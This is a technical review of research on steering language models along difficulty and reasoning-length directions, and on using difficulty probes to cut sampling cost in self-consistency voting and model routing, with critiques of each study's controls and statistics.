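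A null result is informative only if the intervention could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned to check this by steering at the answer position, which should have switched the model to a different answer. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

### Pushing towards "easier"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, using the weights of their AMC difficulty probe as the steering direction. They varied the steering strength from −3 ("easier") to +3 ("harder") and measured single-attempt accuracy. Steering toward "easier" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at −3. Steering toward "harder" generally lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although a strength of +1 helped on hard ones. The paper shows the gains only in a chart,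 without exact effect sizes.

They also report that steering towards "easier" reduced hallucination, by which they mean endless repetition rather than false statements. One problem asks how many positive numbers add up to 96 if their squares add up to 144 and their cubes add up to 216. Without steering, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit. With steering at −3, it wrote a short solution with some Python code and gave the correct answer, 64. On most questions, steering at −3 made answers shorter and increased the amount of code.

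Fewer loops could explain both the shorter answers and the higher accuracy. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers loop until they reach a limit of 3,000 tokens and the other 80 take 500 tokens each, for an average of 1,000. If steering turns half of the loops into normal answers, the average falls to 750, even though the other 80 answers are no shorter. For this reason, *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures length only on answers that didn't fail and reports the failure rate separately.

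Lugoloobi and Russell don't state which layer they steered, and they report no comparison with random directions. Steering in almost any direction might get a model out of a loop. Steering at −3 and +3 had opposite effects, but a random direction could also happen to work better with one sign than the other. The experiment is good evidence that steering can help this model, but weak evidence that the model adjusts its behaviour to difficulty. If it did, making a hard problem look easy should lead it to put in too little effort, not to solve the problem more often.

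### A push that left reasoning length unchanged

The experiment in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* had a pre-registered design and a random-direction control. Ishraq and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-4B at layer 15, just under halfway through the network, along the direction of their probe for reasoning length. They shifted the activations at every prompt token by two standard deviations but did not steer the answer tokens. The model answered 60 problems twice under each condition, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The table shows the change in the natural logarithm of the token count relative to no steering.

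| Push | Probe's reading in layers 16–32 | Actual reasoning length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards longer reasoning | +0.187 | −0.003 (−0.114 to 0.111) |
| Towards shorter reasoning | −0.186 | −0.004 (−0.122 to 0.113) |
| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 (−0.047 to 0.167) |

The pushes made the probes in later layers predict answers about 21% longer or 17% shorter. If the actual lengths had changed as predicted, the two conditions would have differed by 0.26 to 0.37, or 30% to 45%. The observed difference was 0.001, with an interval from −0.099 to 0.111. This rules out the full effect, but a partial effect remains possible because the upper end of the interval is 30% to 43% of the predicted difference. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 96% in every condition, so the pushes did no obvious damage.

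The shift in the later probes is a weaker check than it appears. A hidden state is a running total, so a vector added at layer 15 stays in it unless later layers remove it. If the probes at different layers use similar directions, the later probes will detect the vector even if no component responds to it. A better check would be to steer the same model with a vector already known to change its reasoning length.

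The problems were also fairly easy for the model. Between 7.5% and 9.2% of answers reached the limit, whereas about a third of the answers used to train the probe had reached a limit twice as high. Accuracy was already above 90%, which left little room for the kind of improvement that Lugoloobi and Russell saw in a much weaker model.

### Directions that do change length

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, obtained the largest changes in length. They studied four Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. For each MATH difficulty level, they averaged the hidden states at the marker that opens the model's reasoning, then subtracted the level 1 average from each of the others.

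The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and got longer as the level rose. Some of the similarity comes from subtracting the same level 1 average to get all four vectors, which would give an expected similarity of about 0.5 even if the five averages were unrelated. The steady increase in length is better evidence that the levels lie along a common line.

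Sheng and colleagues then added the average of the four vectors, multiplied by a dose between −0.2 and 0.2, at every layer and every token position. On mathematics, positive doses lengthened the reasoning, while negative doses shortened it and usually lowered accuracy. The final answer hardly changed in length. The table shows their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each.

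| Model | Tokens at −0.2 | Tokens at 0 | Tokens at +0.2 | Accuracy at −0.2 | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 5.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 | 17.4% | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 48.4% | 60.6% | 55.9% |

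The 14B model is an exception, since pushes in both directions shortened its reasoning. At the strongest negative dose, −0.2, three of the models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the dose must have made many of their answers unusable as well as shortening their reasoning.

The vector works at least partly by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Negative doses raise this score, which makes the model more likely to stop. A small change in the score can produce a large change in length, even if the model doesn't estimate difficulty. If the chance of stopping at each token is $p$, the expected length is $1/p$. Lowering the marker's score by $\delta$ at every token multiplies a small $p$ by about $e^{-\delta}$, so the expected length grows by a factor of about $e^{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.2$, an average of 4,000 tokens becomes about 4,900.

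Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the marker's score results from planning rather than causing it. When they multiplied the score by a fixed factor instead of adding the vector, the models became unstable. With a factor of 2, the 7B model's reasoning on MATH-500 fell from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but its final answers grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and its accuracy dropped from 92% to 56%. But doubling a score is much cruder than shifting it slightly, so this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. They also don't report testing whether random vectors of the same size change length.

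Merzouk and colleagues changed answer length by steering at only one layer, along the direction of a probe that estimates how many tokens remain at each point of an answer. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, steering strengths from −8 to +8 changed the average answer on GSM8K from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. They chose the layer and range after seeing the results, and they had no random-direction control either. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), steering along a direction related to the end of reasoning also controlled length fairly smoothly at moderate strengths, but stronger steering lengthened answers by making the model loop.

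### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single difference can explain the results for certain.

| Study | Source of the direction | Where the push was added | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and Russell | Probe for human difficulty | Layer not stated, during generation | "Easier" raised accuracy and shortened answers |
| Sheng and colleagues | Difference between MATH levels | Every layer and position | "Harder" usually lengthened reasoning |
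| Merzouk and colleagues | Probe for remaining length | Layer 24 of 32, every position | Length followed the dose |
| Ishraq and colleagues | Probe for reasoning length | Layer 15 of 32, prompt only | No detectable change in length |

The most suggestive difference between the studies is which tokens they steered. All three studies that found an effect added their vector while the model wrote, so it could act directly whenever stopping was a plausible next step. Ishraq and colleagues steered only the prompt tokens, which can influence the answer only through attention. Their design more directly tests whether an estimate made before the answer affects its length. A useful follow-up would add Sheng and colleagues' vector to the prompt alone and Ishraq and colleagues' direction throughout the answer.

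Sheng and colleagues applied a dose of 0.2 at every layer. If the gap between easy and hard problems were the same at all 28 layers of the 7B model, and no layer removed the additions, they would add up to 5.6 times that gap by the end. Ishraq and colleagues made a single push, which changed the predicted length by only about a fifth. A larger dose might have had an effect, but it would also have been more likely to damage the model.

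Merzouk and colleagues got a smooth response at layer 24 but not at layers 8 and 16. At layer 16, a moderate positive dose made most answers run to the length limit. Ishraq and colleagues' layer 15 is at a similar depth, although the models are different.

**How the direction was fitted.** A regression finds the direction that best predicts difficulty, which may not be the direction in which difficulty changes the hidden state. For example, a regression may give a negative weight to a neuron that responds only to prompt length, to cancel out the effect of length on other neurons. Pushing the hidden state along the regression's direction then lowers that neuron's activation, although harder problems don't. A difference between averages doesn't have this side effect if length is unrelated to difficulty. Shafran and Geva found that outputs were 26% more sensitive to directions obtained from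 averages than to those of linear probes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Lugoloobi and Russell also used probe weights.

Ishraq and colleagues' probes needed 20 to 50 dimensions per layer to reach nearly full accuracy. If these dimensions hold separate clues about difficulty, pushing activations along one weighted combination of them may not reproduce the effect of any real hard problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found a similar limit with a probe that predicts how errors spread through a model's reasoning. Steering along one direction had no more effect than steering along random directions, but using sets of up to eight directions had some effect at large steering strengths.

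In the two studies that used difficulty labels, making problems look easier improved accuracy for Lugoloobi and Russell's model, while making them look harder often improved it for Sheng and colleagues' models. These results are compatible if the pushes mainly affect when a model stops. A model that keeps generating text until it hits the limit would gain from stopping earlier, and one that stops too soon would gain from continuing. Sheng and colleagues' smallest model fits this account. On a task of predicting code output, a dose of −0.2 cut its reasoning from 4,682 to 1,972 tokens and raised its accuracy from 8.7% to 26.3%. Sheng and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer answers that were cut off or strayed from the instructions.

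The experiments show that some directions associated with difficulty can control length, but they don't show that the estimate available at the end of the prompt normally does so.

### The missing experiment on neurons

Researchers have scaled hallucination neurons, shifted ambiguity coordinates and adjusted difficulty-related attention heads. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) steers individual neurons to make reasoning more reliable, but it doesn't select them for their sensitivity to difficulty. A direct test would be to suppress difficulty-sensitive neurons and measure what changes.

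The test needs a small set of neurons, but the ACTSC rule as printed keeps about half of the network or more. One could instead select the 100 neurons with the largest standardised difference between easy and hard problems, then run the test on new problems. Each selected neuron's activation should be replaced with its average, not with zero, because zeroing can break a model for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The averages should be computed separately for question tokens and template tokens. To test the estimate made before the answer, the intervention should cover all the prompt tokens and none of the answer. A second run could also include the answer.

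The control sets should contain random neurons from the same layers, matched for how much their contributions to the hidden state vary between prompts. With 19 such sets, the selected neurons would have a 5% chance of producing the largest effect by luck. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers an example of a clear result. Removing a probe's whole direction changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their influence on the output changed it on 12.1%, compared with 0.7% for random features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed it on only 6.8%, so the neurons that best indicate difficulty may not be the ones that most influence the output.

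Four measurements would cover the main possibilities:

- **Probe reading.** Fit a new difficulty probe to the hidden states of a later layer after suppression. The old probe might fail just because its inputs have changed, whereas a new one shows whether the information is still there.
- **Reasoning length.** Count tokens in completed answers, and report loops and cut-off answers separately.
- **Accuracy.** Include easy problems and an unrelated task, such as trivia, to detect general damage.
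- **Abstention.** Allow the model to decline, and choose one that sometimes does. When Ishraq and colleagues tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B on an existing set of AMC problems rewritten to contain a contradiction, it flagged the contradiction in none of 274 answers, so its rate could not have fallen.

If the model uses the signal, suppression should make it write less on hard problems and more on easy ones, because the rest of the network then receives an average difficulty signal for every problem. These changes could cancel out in the overall average length, so the important comparison is between hard and easy problems. For example, if a model normally writes 1,600 tokens on hard problems and 400 on easy ones, a drop in the ratio from 4 to 3 would be a sign of an effect.

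This comparison needs more data than Ishraq and colleagues had. With 60 problems, their interval for an average difference in log length was about ±0.105. Comparing the change in one half of the problems with the change in the other doubles that width, so an interval of ±0.05 would require about 1,060 problems. Generating two answers per problem under each of 21 conditions (no suppression, the selected set and 19 random sets) would produce about 44,500 answers. Ishraq and colleagues generated about three times that many for one track of their competition.

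The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result, with "changes" meaning changes beyond those caused by the random sets.

| Probe reading | Behaviour | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gets worse | Length or abstention depends less on difficulty, and unrelated tasks are unaffected | The model uses difficulty information from these neurons |
| Gets worse | No change | The neurons contribute to a readable signal that these behaviours don't depend on |
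| No change | No change | Other neurons carry the same information, or the selected ones add little to it |
| No change | Length, accuracy or abstention changes | The neurons matter for something else, such as arithmetic or deciding when to stop |
| Any result | Accuracy falls on easy problems and unrelated tasks too | Suppression damaged the model in general, so the test says little about difficulty |

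The rows with no change in behaviour are informative only if another intervention, such as Sheng and colleagues' vector, changes output length in the same model. The probe reading is a sensible first test because it takes one forward pass per prompt and no generated text. If suppressing the selected neurons affects the reading no more than suppressing random ones, the claim that difficulty is localised in them is already doubtful.

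## Can the signal save computation?

A difficulty signal can save computation even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour. ACTSC, a method from Yoon and colleagues, draws far fewer samples than earlier methods at similar accuracy. On ordinary maths problems, however, much of that saving probably comes from a looser stopping rule that does not use neurons. The evidence is better for hidden-state probes that choose which of several models should answer.

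### Voting and its cost

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled 40 answers per problem and chose the most common one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, with diminishing returns after about 40 samples.

Voting doesn't help equally on every problem. Suppose that all the wrong attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer. If the model is right in 60% of attempts, a vote over 40 answers is right about 90% of the time. If it is right in 95% of attempts, the vote is almost always right, but that is a gain of only 5 points. If it is right in 10%, the vote is almost never right, so a single attempt would be better. (When the wrong answers differ from each other, a correct answer can win with much less than half of the votes.)

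Many of the 40 samples are therefore wasted. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Make Every Penny Count* that voting helps GPT-4 on only 3.8% of GSM8K problems.

One way to waste fewer samples is to stop early. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, draw one answer at a time until the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. If the leader has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, their method, Adaptive-Consistency, computes

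$$P(p > \tfrac{1}{2}), \qquad p \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1),$$

where $p$ is the leader's unknown long-run share of the votes that go to either of the two. Sampling stops when this probability passes 0.95. Four matching answers in a row give 0.97, which is enough. If one answer disagrees, the leader needs six votes. Over 17 datasets, the method needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

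*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which draws answers in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch match. The method cut the number of samples by 80.1% on GSM8K but by only 33.8% on MATH, where answers match less often.

Wang and colleagues added a difficulty estimate before the voting starts. Their method, Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency, has the model rank the problems by difficulty in batches of eight. It then works down from the hardest problem, drawing four answers to each. After 32 problems in a row with unanimous answers, it draws only one answer to each remaining problem. This lowered GPT-4's costs by 65% on average compared with always drawing 40 answers per problem. The ranking takes extra model calls, though, and requires the whole set of problems in advance.

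The number of samples is also an imperfect measure of cost. On MATH, Adaptive-Consistency sampled fewer answers from GPT-4 than fixed voting did but cost 36% more, because it resent the long prompt with each new request.

### How ACTSC decides

ACTSC replaces the ranking with its neuron probe, which predicts the probability that a problem is hard. If that probability is below the dataset average, ACTSC accepts a single answer. Otherwise it draws five answers and stops if one of them meets the 50% frequency threshold. If none does, it draws more and checks again, up to a limit of 40.

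If the first five answers to the earlier problem about the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026 are 49, 49, 7, 1 and 43, the most common answer, 49, has two votes. ACTSC then draws three more answers, because 49 is three votes short of a full window of five. If these are 49, 49 and 7, 49 has four votes out of eight. The algorithm listing counts every answer so far and accepts exactly half, so ACTSC would stop here. The accompanying text describes a window of the five latest answers, in which 49 has only two votes, so sampling would continue. Yoon and colleagues don't specify which version produced their results.

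### Fewer samples at similar accuracy

The table gives the average number of samples per problem and the accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, the only model tested on all five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers expert knowledge in many fields.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 40 / 66.7% | 40 / 16.7% | 40 / 16.7% | 40 / 36.7% | 40 / 56.6% |
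| Adaptive-Consistency | 11.3 / 66.8% | 32.3 / 16.7% | 32.6 / 16.7% | 18.4 / 36.7% | 9.8 / 56.6% |
| Early-Stopping | 16.0 / 66.8% | 37.1 / 16.7% | 37.6 / 16.7% | 24.7 / 36.7% | 13.7 / 56.6% |
| Difficulty-Adaptive | 17.5 / 66.7% | 34.1 / 16.7% | 33.9 / 16.7% | 23.1 / 36.7% | 11.1 / 56.6% |
| ACTSC | 6.7 / 69.6% | 24.7 / 16.7% | 26.2 / 13.3% | 8.7 / 38.5% | 6.6 / 56.4% |

ACTSC used the fewest samples on every benchmark, and it also used the fewest with the other two models on the mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, it averaged 9.7 samples for Qwen2.5-3B and 5.2 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 15.0 and 10.6 for Adaptive-Consistency, the best competing method.

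The savings in tokens are somewhat smaller than the savings in samples. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, ACTSC used 5,700 tokens per problem and fixed voting used 21,200. That is 73% fewer tokens, compared with 83% fewer samples, probably because the problems that get extra samples also have longer solutions. Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency used 9,600 tokens, including its preparation.

The differences in accuracy are harder to interpret. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the apparent drop on AIME 2025 is a single problem. Across six comparisons, covering three models and two editions of AIME, ACTSC solved the same number of problems as fixed voting in three, one fewer in two, and one more in one.

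On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, ACTSC scored 2.9 points higher than fixed voting. The difficulty estimate is unlikely to have caused this gap, because every method draws its answers from the same model, and replacing a vote with a single answer on easy problems should not raise accuracy. Stopping early might help slightly on problems where the most common answer is wrong. The gap may also reflect different kinds of run. All three of ACTSC's MATH-500 scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 500 (348 for Qwen2.5-7B), but fixed voting's 66.71% does not, so ACTSC's score looks like a single run and the baselines look like averages over repeated runs. The evidence supports the claim that ACTSC achieves similar accuracy with fewer samples, but not that it improves accuracy.

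### What the stopping rule contributes

Unlike the methods it is compared with, ACTSC uses a probe of the neurons to decide which problems get a single answer. It also stops sampling the rest at 50% agreement, whereas Yoon and colleagues describe Adaptive-Consistency and Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency as sampling until 95% agreement. They report no run that uses the 50% threshold without the probe, so the results don't separate the effects of these two differences.

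If the implementation of Adaptive-Consistency follows the published rule, its 95% and ACTSC's 50% are on different scales. Aggarwal and colleagues' rule stops when the probability that the leading answer stays ahead reaches 0.95, and a vote of six to one, or 86% agreement, is enough. Requiring more than 95% of the answers to agree would take at least 21 answers in total if one disagreed. ACTSC's rule is much looser than either version, since it stops at three votes to two, when the probability that the leader stays ahead is only 0.66.

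A rough calculation suggests that much of the saving comes from the looser rule. If the scores were spread symmetrically, a probe with its threshold at the mean would rate half of MATH-500 as hard. Qwen2.5-7B averages 6.7 samples per problem overall and uses one for each easy problem, so the hard problems would average 12.4. Without the probe, the looser rule would apply to every problem. If the easy problems all reached a majority in their first five answers, the overall average would rise to only 8.7, still well below the 11.3 of Adaptive-Consistency.

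The overall average could reach 11.3 if the easy problems needed more than five answers, but they would have to average 10.2, almost as many as the hard ones. The probe would then barely separate problems on which the model's answers agree from those on which they don't. So either the looser rule alone beats the rival methods, or the probe is poor at identifying which problems don't need a vote.

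Adaptive-Consistency could also use a looser threshold. On GSM8K, Aggarwal and colleagues found that as they raised the threshold, accuracy levelled off while the number of samples rose increasingly fast. They also tried stopping when the most common answer's share of the votes passed a set level, which resembles ACTSC's rule, but this was less accurate than their own rule for the same number of samples. A fair comparison would therefore lower Adaptive-Consistency's threshold until it used about 6.7 samples, as ACTSC did.

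Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison for their hidden-state estimator. They changed only the method of estimating difficulty and kept the sampling rule, which took a vote over ten answers for hard questions. On three benchmarks, their estimator gave higher accuracy than five alternatives with fewer or similar numbers of tokens. Having the model rate each question's difficulty used fewer tokens but lowered accuracy, because the model called most questions easy. The quality of the estimate evidently matters, but the experiment doesn't show how good it has to be, because none of the five alternatives was a simple text classifier or a random choice.

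### A threshold that depends on the other problems

ACTSC's threshold is the mean score for the whole dataset, so ACTSC has to score every problem before it can apply the threshold to any of them. Scoring is fairly quick, at 0.59 seconds per problem in the test on AIME 2025. But a service that answers questions as they arrive would have to set the threshold from earlier questions, and Yoon and colleagues don't test this.

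The same problem can also be treated differently depending on the other problems in the set. A problem with a score of 0.6 gets a vote if the mean is 0.5, but only a single answer in a harder set where the mean is 0.8. Even if the model could solve every problem in a set at the first attempt, some would still score above the mean and get at least five samples each.

The AIME 2025 result gives some idea of how the threshold worked in practice. An average of 26.2 samples over 30 problems is 786 samples in total. If ACTSC treated $h$ problems as hard, with at most 40 samples each, and gave the rest one sample, then

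$$40h + (30 - h) \ge 786, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \ge \frac{756}{39} \approx 19.4 .$$

At least 20 of the 30 problems were therefore treated as hard. A threshold at the mean can produce this result if most scores are close together at the top and a few low ones pull the mean down.

The published figures are consistent with the number being either 20 or 29. If it was exactly 20, those problems averaged 38.8 samples, so nearly every problem in that group reached the limit, and almost all of the saving came from the ten problems that got one answer. If it was 29, that group averaged 27 samples, and the looser stopping rule produced most of the saving.

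Accuracy can't show whether the probe picked the right problems either. Fixed voting solved only five of the 30. Ten problems chosen at random for a single answer would include 1.7 of those five on average, and each would be lost only if that answer was wrong. Random choice would therefore lose fewer than two problems on average, and ACTSC lost one.

### Choosing between models

Lugoloobi and colleagues used hidden-state probes for a different decision, which of five options should answer a problem. The options were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each option has its own probe, which estimates the chance $\hat{p}_i$ that a majority vote over five of its answers will be correct. The router picks the option with the highest value of

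$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda\, c_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the option's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters.

Here is an invented example with a small model that costs 0.1, a large one that costs 1, and $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Problem | Small model's chance | Large model's chance | Small model's value | Large model's value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 | Small |
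| Demanding | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.60 | Large |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.10 | Small |

A problem goes to the large model only when that model's chance of success is more than 0.18 higher than the small model's. The nearly hopeless problem is the hardest of the three, but it goes to the small model because the large one is barely more likely to solve it. ACTSC would probably rate the same problem as hard and draw up to 40 samples for it.

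The table gives results on the 5,000 MATH test problems, with costs based on a commercial provider's prices.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
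| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router based on text embeddings | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Perfect knowledge of each option's success | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matches the accuracy of high effort at 69% lower cost, which is where the abstract's "up to 70%" comes from. But medium effort is nearly as accurate as high effort at less than a third of the cost. The router is 0.7 points more accurate than medium effort and costs 7% more. In a simpler test, a single probe decided when to pass problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. This matched the accuracy of medium effort at 17% lower cost, which is a more realistic estimate of the saving.

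The probes clearly improve routing on MATH. With $\lambda = 0.10$, the router sent 40% of the problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and almost none to high effort. Assigning problems at random in the same proportions would give about 87% accuracy on average, five points below the router's. With 5,000 problems, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that on AIME 2025 the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at 37% lower cost, though their figures of $1.15 and $1.75 imply 34%. This result is much weaker than the one on MATH. They swept $\lambda$ on the same 30 problems, and accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.3% when $\lambda$ fell from 0.08 to 0.04. Assigning problems at random in the router's proportions would solve about 26, while the router solved 28. Success is also harder to predict at high reasoning effort, and on AIME problems the probe for high effort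 scored below chance, with AUROCs of 0.29 and 0.38 in two analyses.

GSM8K leaves little for a router to do. Always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives 94.5% for $0.43, and the router reaches the same accuracy for $0.47.

The router based on text embeddings did badly on MATH because it sent 94% of the problems to high effort. It poorly represents text-only routing in general. Word counts predict whether GPT-OSS-20B's majority vote will succeed on MATH with an AUROC of 0.77–0.78, compared with 0.84–0.86 for the hidden-state probes. A router that used word-count predictions in the same formula might achieve much of the saving, but Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report one.

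### A router that reads only the text

Huang and colleagues built a router from word counts for the planning tasks in ACPBench-Hard. By default, Qwen3.5-27B reasoned step by step, which solved 61.3% of the problems. For tasks about what can ever happen in a simulated world, the router could instead add evidence from an exact planning program, such as the complete list of facts that can become true.

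A router with the true task labels raised accuracy to 63.3%. A TF-IDF and logistic regression router that used only the problem's text, without any activations, reached the same accuracy. The test used kinds of simulated world that were absent from this router's training data, so it hadn't just memorised the names of objects.

The gain depended more on the planner's evidence than on the routing. When the model had to write its own program to explore the simulated world, the router with true labels fell to 54.8%, well below the default, and used more tokens. Routing by task also had little advantage over routing by difficulty, where difficulty was measured by how often problems had been solved before. It beat only one of 51 difficulty-based settings on both accuracy and cost.

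Recognising one of eight task types is much easier than judging the difficulty of a maths problem, because each type has its own question format. The result shows that the text is enough to choose the right treatment when that depends on the kind of question, but not that it is enough to tell which of two similar algebra problems needs a vote.

### What neurons would have to add

A lightweight text classifier is enough when a problem's wording shows which treatment it needs. It is also the only option for people who use a closed model through an API and can't read its activations. It may be good enough when mistakes do little harm. If ACTSC wrongly rates an easy problem as hard, the model generates four extra answers, provided that the first five mostly agree.

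The neurons would be worth using only if they outperformed the text classifier and also matched a probe on the whole hidden state. Selecting neurons saves no computation compared with that probe, and ACTSC's selection rule, as printed, would keep far more neurons than the hidden state has coordinates.

It would also help to predict the gain from voting instead of difficulty. The gain is the chance that the vote is right minus the chance that a single answer is right. In the earlier example, it is about 30 points for the problem the model solves 60% of the time, 5 points for the one it solves 95% of the time, and −10 points for the one it solves 10% of the time. A neuron selected using MATH levels could respond equally to the first and last problems, since both may be level 5.

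Testing this would need almost no new computation. Fixed voting already requires 40 answers to every problem, so researchers could store them and replay ACTSC's stopping rule on them, changing only how they choose the problems that get a single answer. They could compare the neurons with a hidden-state probe, word counts and a random choice, and include a version that votes on every problem. If the neurons contribute to the saving, ACTSC should be more accurate than the random and word-count versions at the same average number of samples. To justify selecting neurons, it would also have to match the hidden-state version.
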